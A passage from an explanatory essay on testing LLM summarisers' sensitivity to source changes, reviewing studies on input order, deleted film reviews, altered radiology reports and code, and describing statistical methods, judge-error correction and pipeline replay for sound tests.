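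The tool for the medical reviews was much weaker. It classified texts by whether they reported a statistically significant effect, and its classifications of the human summaries matched the pooled statistics only 69% of the time. In one case, the pooled trials showed that ibuprofen helped children with migraine. The human authors wrote cautiously that it "appears to improve" pain, and the tool classified this as no significant difference.

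### Shuffled sources

To test whether models respond too much to changes in their input, DeYoung and colleagues put each set of inputs into 100 random orders and summarised every version. For GPT-4, they used only ten orders for each of 100 sets to save money. The tone of the film summaries varied noticeably with the order. In the medical reviews, some models' conclusions about whether a treatment worked also changed, though GPT-4's changed less than most.

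The smaller models generated text by a method that always gives the same output for the same input, so their variation must come from the order. GPT-4 normally picks its words partly at random, so some of its variation may come from that randomness.

Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They shuffled the documents in five collections of news, medical studies and scientific papers, and found no significant change in summary quality except in one news collection. The documents in that collection came partly sorted by relevance, so the models had probably learned during training to favour the early ones.

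Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Giorgi and colleagues scored each summary by its similarity to one human-written reference summary, using word overlap and BERTScore, which compares meaning. Such measures can easily miss a reversal of tone. If the reference is "Most critics liked the film", the summary "Most critics disliked the film" shares four of its five words, while "Reviewers were largely positive about it" shares none.

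They also compared average scores before and after shuffling, which can hide changes that cancel out, as in Thatikonda and colleagues' logic puzzles. DeYoung and colleagues measured how far the scores for each film's summaries spread around that film's mean. This difference in method may matter more than whether the teams measured words or tone, because DeYoung and colleagues found that word-overlap scores for individual films also varied with the input order. The two teams also used different texts, and news reports of one event probably conflict less than reviews of one film.

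Another result from Giorgi and colleagues shows that similarity to a reference is weak evidence that a system used its sources. In one medical collection, each set of studies came with a background section. Copying that section scored only 0.2 points below the best trained summariser. A system that copied it would ignore every study, so it would pass any test that reorders them.

Giorgi and colleagues used BERTScore to compare summaries with a reference summary. Comparing summaries with their sources gives a different result. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, took 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. By BERTScore, the overviews were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, whatever its stance,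 and the second and third positions did not differ. This doesn't necessarily mean the overviews favoured the first article's stance, since they could also have borrowed its facts or structure.

### Where the important document sits

The order of the sources can also affect how faithful a summary is to them. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had several models summarise sets of documents and used a checking tool to decide whether the sources supported each summary sentence. On most collections, sentences about the first and last documents were more often faithful than those about the middle ones.

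They then rearranged the documents so that the most important ones came first, in the middle or last. These are the percentages of GPT-4o's summary content that the tool judged faithful:

| Collection | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sections of papers (ArXiv) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
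| Sections of medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important documents in only two of the five collections. Wan and colleagues write that summaries were generally most faithful with the original order or with important documents first, but putting those documents last beat putting them first in four collections, mostly by less than a point. The only large effect was in the sets of 100 documents, which run to about 88,000 words, where moving the important documents from the start to the end raised the score by 22 points. This fits their finding that models focus more on the end as the input gets longer. A pipeline whose summaries don't depend on the order of 20 film reviews could therefore still be affected by the order of 2,000.

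The smaller differences are weak evidence because the checking tool's balanced accuracy against human judgements was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did about as well when used as the judge, but its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points when the researchers reordered the sources it was checking against. A tester who uses a language model to detect order effects may therefore be measuring the judge's order effects too. Wan and colleagues recommend checking each sentence against one document at a time and keeping the best match.

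Three attempted remedies produced less faithful summaries than a single plain prompt. The first summarised each document separately and then merged the summaries, the second updated a running summary with each new document, and the third combined summaries made from every possible document order. The running summary tended to stick to either the first document or the last. Splitting the work into a prompt chain doesn't automatically remove order effects, since each merge is another chance to lose or distort something.

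More recent evidence on order is mixed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model represented early and late comments about equally well when summarising up to 1,000 public comments. But that analysis tested whether comments in some positions were better represented on average, so shuffling the comments could still change individual summaries. In question answering, *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports that reordering the documents around the one containing the answer was enough to make Qwen3 models give unsupported answers, especially when the document with the answer came late. Larger models were also affected, but less so.

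### Deleted reviews

The test for too little response used films with mixed reviews. DeYoung and colleagues deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none remained, leaving the negative ones in place. They then did the same with the negative reviews. The fit between the positive share and the tone of the summaries was as follows:

| Summariser | R² with all reviews | R² after deletions |
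|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| QT (selects sentences from the reviews) | 0.59 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 went from having the best fit in the study to having a worse fit than several much smaller models. However, R² doesn't show whether a summariser responds enough. In these results it is the square of the correlation coefficient, which depends on how closely the points follow a line, not on how steep the line is. A summariser that always changed its tone by exactly half the right amount would have an R² of 1.

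The slope of the line measures how much the tone score changes as the share of positive reviews changes. If that share falls from 60% to 43%, the score falls by 17 points with a slope of 1 and by 8.5 points with a slope of 0.5. The staff's summaries had a slope of about 1, while the models' slopes were generally lower. The models' summaries tended to stay high or low in tone until the mix of reviews had changed a great deal, and then switch.

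The comparison with the staff isn't entirely fair, because they wrote only about complete sets of reviews. Their slope describes differences between films, but the models also had to respond to changes within one film, where the positive share may be a poor target. The negative reviews of a film that divided critics are probably milder than those of a notorious flop. With every positive review removed, the expected share is zero for both films, but a good summary should still sound less harsh for the film that divided critics.

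DeYoung and colleagues speculate that GPT-4's score fell steeply because models may have memorised the original summaries, or because the task is harder without the most strongly worded reviews. GPT-4 could also have drawn on the film's reputation, since the prompt included the title. This would explain both of its scores, because a film's reputation matches the complete set of reviews but no longer does once half the reviews on one side are deleted. Function names had a similar effect in Ismailov and Asanova's programming tests, where models often solved the original problem after most of its description had been removed. But GPT-4 also started with a better fit than the other models, so its score had further to fall, and the experiment didn't include a version without titles.

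In the medical collection, the researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials until the pooled result should have flipped between significant and not significant. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64% to 53%. This drop only weakly supports the film result, because the tool often misreads human summaries.

### Choosing among several drafts

To remedy this, DeYoung and colleagues had each model write five varied drafts. Software estimated the target tone by classifying the individual reviews, then picked the draft whose tone came closest. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, which 37% of critics liked, the drafts scored between 0.24 and 0.43, and the closest scored 0.41.

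This raised PRIMERA's R² from 0.61 to 0.75 but GPT-4's only from 0.808 to 0.814. When the software used the actual positive share instead of its own estimate, GPT-4's R² reached 0.91. GPT-4 had therefore usually written a suitable draft, but the software failed to pick it because its estimate of the target was inaccurate. Like counting the labels in code, this remedy depends on accurate labels.

The gains also result partly from using the same measurement model to choose the drafts and to score them. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which was which, and preferred the selected drafts. But those pairs came from the fifth of cases where the two summaries differed most in tone, so the benefit for a typical film is probably smaller. The published scores are for complete sets of reviews, so they don't show whether selection would help after some reviews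 are deleted.

For the medical reviews, the software could also return no summary when no draft matched the expected finding. With GPT-4 it returned none 45% of the time, and the summaries it did return were no more accurate than before.

### Altered words in radiology reports

Deleting reviews changes the balance of opinion, whereas other experiments change a single fact and check whether the summary reports the new one. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) did this with the concluding sections of 300 scan reports. Some edits replaced medical terms with others that changed the meaning, such as "mild" with "severe", using a radiologist-checked list of 247 terms. Others removed whole findings.

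Six models rewrote the original and edited reports for patients, with two different prompts and five levels of editing, which gave 18,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-5 then judged whether each new summary reflected the edit fully, partly or not at all. For GPT-5-mini, the best model on most measures, the results with the detailed and the concise prompt were:

| Edit | Fully reflected | Partly reflected |
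|---|---|---|
| Replaced terms | 39.9% and 39.0% | 42.0% and 43.4% |
| Removed findings | 89.8% and 86.8% | Not reported separately |

The contrast is less surprising than it seems, because a model that describes only its source will automatically leave out a removed finding. A replaced word, however, affects the summary only if the model preserves the change when putting the source into plain language. Good results on removals are also weak evidence of how a model will handle the film reviews, where deleting six favourable ones requires it to weigh up the rest again.

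The low score for replaced terms could come partly from the number of edits. The researchers replaced one term at the lightest level, up to four at the next and up to 16 at the heaviest. Across all six models, the odds of full reflection with up to 16 edits were 0.55 times the odds with one. If GPT-5-mini followed the same pattern, its average of 39% to 40% would mean about 49% with one edit and 35% at each of the heavier levels. About half of the single edits would still not have been fully reflected, so the number of edits would explain only part of the low score.

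That estimate also makes it unclear what a top score means. If each edit had an independent 49% chance of coming through, all four would come through only 6% of the time, not 35%. The difference could arise because edits to the same report succeed or fail together. But the judge may also have been lenient with long lists, since the scoring instructions asked for changes to be "clearly reflected" without stating that every change had to be.

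A second possible excuse, that some edits made no medical sense, fits the results only in part. The researchers deliberately included substitutions that might occur through a dictation error, such as a collapsed lung for a blood clot, and a model that restored the likely meaning would be scored as missing the edit. But GPT-5-mini missed only 8% of changes to disease names, which include many of the strangest edits. It missed 21% of changes to descriptive words such as "substantial" and 22% of changes to expressions of certainty, and most of these changes were plausible. It missed changes to anatomical terms most often, at 24%, and implausibility may have contributed there.

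The task itself probably explains more. In one case, an edit changed mildly enlarged lymph nodes to markedly enlarged ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the patient about "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", which is true of both the original and the edited report. A summary for patients has to drop some detail, and the detailed prompt also told models to avoid needlessly alarming language. Leaving out the change is still a failure if the patient needed to know how enlarged the nodes were.

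The third problem is the judge's reliability. Two radiologists rated 105 of the summaries, and on sensitivity to edits the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with scores of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable for a judge but leaves considerable uncertainty in any percentage based on its ratings. The results also changed with the judge. MedGemma, a medical model, ranked the small Qwen 3 model among the three most faithful summarisers, although GPT-5 had judged fewer than half of the Qwen model's summaries faithful. Paschali and colleagues nevertheless describe the rankings as consistent when MedGemma did the judging.

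The study also found signs that summaries changed too much. When the researchers replaced terms in the reports, about 15% of GPT-5-mini's summaries altered or lost a fact that the researchers had not edited, and 28% to 30% contained new details. Nearly half of the additions that the researchers sorted by hand were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't support. Under the judge's instructions, a detail counted as new only if it was missing from both the original and edited reports and from the summary of the original. But the researchers ran the models only once on each report, with a setting that makes their wording vary, so many of these details might have appeared in a second summary of the unedited report.

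### Explanations of altered code

Computer programs make a cleaner test because a small edit can indisputably change what a program does. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain Python programs in plain English before and after one deliberate change to the code. Human raters, rather than a judge model, then decided whether the two explanations revealed the change. Two raters who judged the same 324 cases agreed on 97% of them.

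GPT-4's success depended heavily on the complexity of the program. Its explanations revealed 77% of changes to single functions but only 17% of changes to programs that run several processes at once. Those programs were also longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of complexity and length. The location of the change made no clear difference.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2 the same 150 changes to short programs written by people:

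| Planted change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| A comparison or arithmetic operator changed | 44% | 88% |
| A number or other value changed | 58% | 92% |
| All changes | 49% | 85% |

The failures took two forms, which the radiology scores combine. Some explanations were too general to mention the altered detail, so they were true of both versions. Others described the usual program instead of the one in the prompt. One function was supposed to return the smallest item in a sorted structure called a heap. The researchers changed it to return the last item, but GPT-4 still wrote that it "returns the smallest element in the heap". In another program, a line printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept its old label, "Wallet", and GPT-4 reported that the line printed wallet balances.

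The second form of failure resembles a summary based on a film's reputation, since the model relies more on its expectations than on the text. A vague summary needs a different remedy, such as asking for more detail. GPT-5.2 often detected when a program departed from the usual pattern, and it labelled more than 48% of the changes it detected as mistakes. It may do less well with changes that don't look like mistakes. If so, its 85% result would be a poor guide to its performance on film reviews, where a split of 6 positive and 8 negative is no more suspicious than one of 12 positive and 8 negative.

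### Lost qualifications and unusual opinions

Researchers can also test whether summaries respond too little to their sources by checking whether details in the source reach the summary, which requires no edits to the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific source texts, looking for conclusions broader than the original. For example, if a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 40 elderly patients, a summary that says the drug reduces pain has generalised too far.

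DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt explicitly asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in likelihood is smaller. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the corresponding figure for the models would be 55%, which is less than three times as high.

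A summary that drops a limit on scope keeps the main finding but loses the words that restrict it, much as GPT-5-mini often lost descriptive words and expressions of certainty from radiology reports. A film summary would have the same fault if it turned "most critics who had read the novel liked it" into "most critics liked it".

Summaries can also underrepresent unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* covers 18 models that summarised up to 300 people's answers to each of ten questions on public issues. A specially trained judge scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. The roughly one-tenth of answers least like their neighbours scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was only 0.001.

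The gap is consistent but small, about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale used for the human ratings that trained the judge. The judge is also imprecise. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, although general-purpose models did much worse. "Minority" here means an unusual answer, such as one that supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. A short summary of 300 answers can reasonably omit that, but a summary of 20 film reviews can't reasonably omit that eight critics disliked the film.

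For each of two questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Those who said yes were again less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Surprisingly, this group had an overlap of under 10% with the people whose answers the software classed as unusual. Some were unsure, which suggests that summaries may represent confident statements better than hesitant ones.

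### What is known about newer models

GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4 on planted changes in short programs. It is the newest model in any of these experiments, though the GPT-6 models have since replaced it. Progress on other tests is less clear. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. The gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, from the smallest Qwen3 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

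The test closest to the film pipeline, which deletes reviews from one side, included only one large general-purpose model, GPT-4. Newer models can count 20 labels more reliably. But if GPT-4's problem was that it recalled the films from training, a newer model might still have it, because it is likely to recall more films and recall them better.

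## How to build a sound sensitivity test for a summariser

A developer can use the deletion test to check whether a newer model responds to deleted reviews. Besides a summary from before the deletion and one from after, the developer needs a predicted change, a measure of tone with a known error, edits that change only what they should, repeated runs, and a record of the intermediate results in case the test fails.

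### Predict the change

The prediction comes from the instructions. Deleting 6 of the 12 positive reviews lowers the positive share from 60% to 43%, so the summary should become less favourable. Predicting the size of the change requires a scale. If a tone score of 60 means that the summary reads as if 60% of critics liked the film, the score should fall by 17 points.

The third instruction requires only that the tone match the count, and "mixed" arguably matches both 12–8 and 6–8. A developer who wants to require a 17-point change should put the scale in the prompt. Otherwise, we can predict the direction of the change more confidently than its size. The deletion also reverses the majority, so the summary should no longer report that most critics liked the film.

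For invariance tests, the developer should decide in advance how much change is acceptable, because two sets of summaries will rarely have exactly the same average tone. For example, the developer might allow the average to change by up to 5 points after shuffling the reviews.

### Measure the tone and the error in the measurement

Suppose a judge model reads each summary and decides whether it reports that most critics liked the film. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's mistakes distort the result. Let θ be the true share of summaries that report this, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises one that does, and q₀ the probability that it recognises one that doesn't. On average, the judge will report a share of

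p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Any change in θ therefore changes p by q₀ + q₁ − 1 times as much. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, this factor is 0.6. When the true share θ falls from 90% to 20%, the reported share p falls only from 84% to 42%. A poor judge can thus make a summariser seem less responsive than it is.

Rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

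People have to label some of the summaries to estimate q₀ and q₁. With the error rates above and a reported share of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples would give a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, provided the judge has assessed a very large number of summaries. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small, and can be biased when that set differs from the outputs under test. The labelled summaries should therefore come from the pipeline being tested and include summaries of both the original and the edited reviews.

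A numerical tone score can shrink differences in the same way. To check, the developer can have people rate a sample of summaries on the same scale, then calculate how much the tool's score changes for each one-point difference in their ratings.

A judge model can agree well with people overall and still have a bias that affects the comparison. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), nine models turned lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, and others contained swapped names, places or dates. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored sentences from false lists 0.18 points lower for faithfulness, on a five-point scale, than those from true lists. Kimi K3, which agreed better with human ratings, scored them only 0.05 points lower. DeepSeek's scores had been within one point of the human score 81% of the time, so this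 agreement rate did not reveal the problem. Kimi's scores were also higher than human scores, by 0.35 points on true lists but only 0.16 on false ones, and that difference is larger than the effect it had measured.

Adding a second judge model is a weak safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges pass wrong answers they would have given themselves, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across different kinds of judge and across vendors. In the film test, the judge should see only the summary, without the reviews or the film's title, so that it can't repeat the summariser's misreading of a sarcastic review or rely on the film's reputation. It may still misread the summary, which is why the human labels matter. They matter more if the developer also wants to compare the pipeline with human writers, because *Blind to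 the Human Touch* (2026) found that judge models tend to prefer summaries by other models, especially when these share little wording with the human ones.

### Choose sources and write the edits

Famous sources are a poor choice, as *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) shows. In this study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 25 classic books, both from memory and from the full text. Judge models usually found the full-text summaries more complete, but for a few books, including *Ulysses* in most comparisons, they preferred the summaries from memory. A good summary of a famous source is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text it was given. The prompt for the full-text summaries told the models not to use prior knowledge, but the experiment couldn't show whether they complied.

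Invented reviews of an invented film avoid this problem, and their author knows the right label for each one. But they may be tidier than real reviews, so the developer should repeat the test on some real films, with and without their titles. If the summaries' tone tracks the deletions more closely without the title, the film's reputation was probably influencing the summaries.

The edits need checking too. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) presents a method for detecting facts that a summary leaves out, which involves replacing those facts in the source. A valid replacement has to change the fact instead of rewording it, keep the same type of information and grammatical form, and remain plausible in context. An automated audit still found defects in 12 of the 80 test items. In some, the software had replaced letters inside a longer word, and in others it had changed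 only one of two statements of the same fact. The film test could have the second problem if a negative review mentions that "everyone else adored it", because that evidence would remain after the positive reviews were deleted.

Software can screen edits, but people should check a sample. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a judge model filtered reworded questions, and then people assessed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed that the questions asked for the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. For *perturber*, checking the edits also exposed two defects in the editing software.

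An implausible edit creates another ambiguity, because the model may be correcting what looks like a mistake. Kochelka and colleagues found that false information had only a small average effect, but it had a clear effect in individual cases. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, for example, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620. *Task Matters* (2025) separates plausible contradictions from implausible ones. In its example, a reader might accept that Mars's gravity caused the grooves on its moon Phobos, but not that a dance party did. Deleting six positive reviews of an unknown film leaves the input plausible, but deleting every positive review of a celebrated film might not.

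### Add control edits

Deleting six reviews changes the balance of opinion, but it also shortens the input and removes particular words. Control edits show how much of the summariser's response comes from these side effects. Karkehabadi and colleagues used several control edits, and their results show why one is not enough.

Their method keeps a summary S fixed and measures how probable a language model finds it before and after an edit to the source. If the summary consists of T tokens, s₁ to s_T, its score given source X is

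ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

This is the average log-probability of each token, given the source and the summary so far. Dividing by T stops long summaries from scoring lower merely because they are long. If X′ₖ is the source with the target fact replaced by the k-th of K alternatives, the average drop is

Δ = (1/K) Σ [ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′ₖ)].

In one example, a meeting transcript states that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The replacements for that figure are two thirds, one half and one third. These changes should make a summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" much less probable but hardly affect one that mentions only "a large share". A small drop in probability therefore suggests that the summary omits the fact.

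The researchers tested the method with four open models on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the target fact, and the other left it out or made it vaguer. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission receives a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

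| Edit to the source | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the target fact, averaging up to three replacements | 0.76–0.83 |
| Replace the target fact once | 0.71–0.78 |
| Use a replacement meant for a different item (shuffled edits) | 0.53–0.55 |
| Delete the target fact | 0.73–0.79 |
| Delete unrelated text | 0.49–0.53 |
| Replace the target fact once, then subtract the effect of rewording it | 0.59–0.62 |

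The low scores for shuffled edits and unrelated deletions show that the edit has to affect the right fact. Rewording is a more serious problem. A summary that copies the word "simple" from the source may become less probable when that word is changed to "straightforward", even though the meaning is the same. After the adjustment for rewording, the method did no better than the best ordinary text comparison, which scored 0.64 without editing the source.

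The adjustment may exaggerate the problem, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another adds noise, which alone would lower the AUROC. The adjusted figures also cover only 76 of the 80 pairs. But a tester who used only shuffled edits and unrelated deletions would have missed the sensitivity to wording.

COVERAGE-TRACE requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also measures whether an existing summary depends on a fact, not whether the pipeline would write a different summary after the edit. For the film pipeline, the developer can use the same kinds of control but generate new summaries each time:

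| Edit to the 20 reviews | Purpose | New split | Expected tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete six positive reviews | Main test | 6–8 | 43 |
| Delete three positive and two negative | Effect of losing text | 9–6 | 60 |
| Delete six reviews from positions chosen for another film | Shuffled edit | Varies | The new positive share |
| Paraphrase six positive reviews | Effect of wording | 12–8 | 60 |
| Delete all 12 positive reviews | Check that the test can detect a large change | 0–8 | 0 |

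### Run every version repeatedly

Two runs of a pipeline on the same reviews can produce different summaries, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note that outputs still aren't exactly reproducible. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 54 successful runs by groups of cooperating agents on web tasks three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A film pipeline should vary much less, but the developer has to run the unedited version several times to find out.

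*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) shows how to allow for this variation. In one example, someone asks a model for a treatment recommendation, changes the gender in the prompt and receives different advice. One answer to each prompt can't show whether the edit caused the change, because the model might have given different advice even if the prompt had stayed the same.

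They therefore compare output distributions. An output distribution consists of all the outputs a system could give for an input, with their probabilities. If D is the distribution for the original input and D′ the one for the edited input, the null hypothesis is that the edit has no effect:

H₀: D = D′.

The test takes k outputs from each distribution and measures how similar they are in meaning. It compares the similarities among the original outputs with those between the original and edited outputs. The difference is the effect size, which estimates how far the outputs have shifted.

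To find out whether chance could explain the shift, the test pools all 2k outputs, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the effect size again. It does this B times. If c of the random splits give an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B).

A p-value of 0.02 means that, if the edit had no effect, a shift at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With three outputs from each version, there are only 20 ways to split them into two groups of three, so p can hardly fall below 0.05.

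The effect size also needs a point of comparison. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a comedian before answering a health question, the effect size was 0.32, which was statistically significant. Telling it to act as a doctor gave a non-significant 0.22, so an effect size that large can occur without any detectable change.

This measure gives the size of a difference but not its direction, and similarity in meaning may not capture tone well. For the film test, the developer can instead use the difference in average tone as the effect size and keep the random splits.

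### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose ten runs on the original 20 reviews have an average tone of 62, and ten runs after deleting six positive reviews have an average of 55. Both sets have a standard deviation of 6. The tone has fallen by 7 points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(6²/10 + 6²/10) ≈ 2.68.

For two sets of ten, the 95% interval extends about 2.10 standard errors either side of the estimate:

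7 ± 2.10 × 2.68, or about 1.4 to 12.6.

The whole interval lies above zero and below 17, so the response is real but smaller than the procedure requires. With 40 runs of each version and the same averages, the interval would narrow to between 4.3 and 9.7.

The conclusion that the response is too small depends on the tone score being accurate. If human ratings showed that the score moves only 0.7 points for each point of real change, the predicted fall would be 12 points. That is inside the interval from ten runs, so inaccuracy in the score could explain the whole shortfall.

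### Compare the result with harmless edits

A significant difference still doesn't show that the model responded to the balance of opinion, because almost any edit will produce one given enough runs. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B two almost identical questions about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. They collected about 170,000 answers to each question, and 87.0% were yes for one and 94.8% for the other.

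In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of each edit with that of a harmless paraphrase. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. In a separate experiment with two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

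The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit. On one question in that experiment, 6% of answers changed when the paraphrases altered 5% of the text, rising to 14% when they altered 60%. A light paraphrase would therefore be too weak a control for deleting six reviews. Yang and colleagues also point out that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

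Suppose that, in the invented example, the control that deletes three positive and two negative reviews has an average tone of 60 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6. The main edit then lowers the tone by 5 points more than the control does, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 10.6. The summaries have changed, but they may have responded only to the loss of text and not to the balance of reviews. With 40 runs of each, the interval would be 2.3 to 7.7, enough to show that the balance had an effect.

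Invariance tests need a different calculation, because finding no significant difference may only mean that there were too few runs. *GENIE* (2026) describes an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is larger than a preset margin unless the data rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

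Suppose shuffling the reviews lowers the average tone from 62 to 61, with ten runs for each order. The 90% interval for the drop is −3.7 to 5.7, which extends past the 5-point limit, so the pipeline hasn't passed, even though the drop is far from statistically significant. With 40 runs for each order and the same averages, the interval is −1.2 to 3.2 and the pipeline passes.

### Allow for many tests and look at individual films

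Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate and no edit has any effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The worked example has a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant for a single planned test. If it were one of four tests, the threshold would be 0.0125 and the result would not be significant.

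That correction is strict, and with hundreds of edits it makes real effects much harder to detect. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. It suits a developer who wants a list of likely faults to investigate.

Ten runs on one film show only how the pipeline handles that film. To generalise to other films, the developer needs to test many films and count each film, not each run, as one observation. Otherwise, 100 runs on a single unusual film would look like strong evidence about films in general.

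The average over films can also hide opposite errors, as in the logic puzzles. If the tone falls by 17 points for five films and rises by 3 for another five, the average fall is 7, the same as in the worked example. A plot with one point per film would show the difference.

Reducing each summary to a yes-or-no verdict also loses information. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person a woman consistently shifted the model's underlying preference towards "nurse". A numerical tone score can detect such small shifts even when no verdict changes.

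### Replay the pipeline to find the failing step

If the tone doesn't change as expected after the deletion, the developer can read the trace to look for the cause, but this is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, the best judge models identify the step responsible for an agent's failure only about 14% of the time. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure much more reliably than the step where it happened. Both papers recommend changing a step and rerunning the system from that point.

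For the film pipeline, this means saving the labels and the count from every run and working through the steps in order:

1. If any labels are wrong, replace them with the right ones and run the counting and the summary again. If the tone becomes right, the labelling was at fault.
2. If the labels are right but the count is wrong, replace the count and run only the summary again.
3. If the count is right and the tone is still wrong, the fault is in the last step.

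Every step after the replacement has to run again, as *CausalFlow* (2026) specifies. A developer who corrects the labels but keeps the old count gives the last call contradictory information.

Chawla and Koul show that replaying the suspect step from a record can hide whether a fix works. In one of their examples, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A test that replayed every recorded result reported the same failure whether or not the developer had added a check to prevent it, because the new code never ran. A test that replayed only the model's first response and ran the remaining steps distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code in all six of their examples. They used simulated models, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't show how well it handles variation in a real model's responses.

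Luan and colleagues did use a real model. Rerunning a failed task from the start reproduced the failure 68% of the time, while replaying the record up to the failing step and continuing from there reproduced it 81% of the time. The remaining variation came largely from the steps that ran again, so the developer also needs to run the pipeline several times from each replay point.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the fault is fixed. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The system failed because it couldn't obtain the weather records. When rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but stated that it had relied on general historical patterns.

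If the fault is in the last step, replay can also show what the tone depends on. The developer gives the last call each combination of reviews and count, including the ones that don't match. These average tones are invented:

| Reviews in the last call | Count given as 12–8 | Count given as 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 62 | 60 |
| The 14 left after the deletion | 57 | 55 |

Changing the count lowers the tone by 2 points, and changing the reviews lowers it by 5. The model takes most of its tone directly from the reviews, as expected from the argument from restricted context. With a standard deviation of 6, the developer would need about 35 runs of each combination to estimate either effect to within 2 points. The mismatched combinations may also lead the model to treat the count as unreliable, which would make their results less representative of ordinary runs.

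### What a pass or a fail shows

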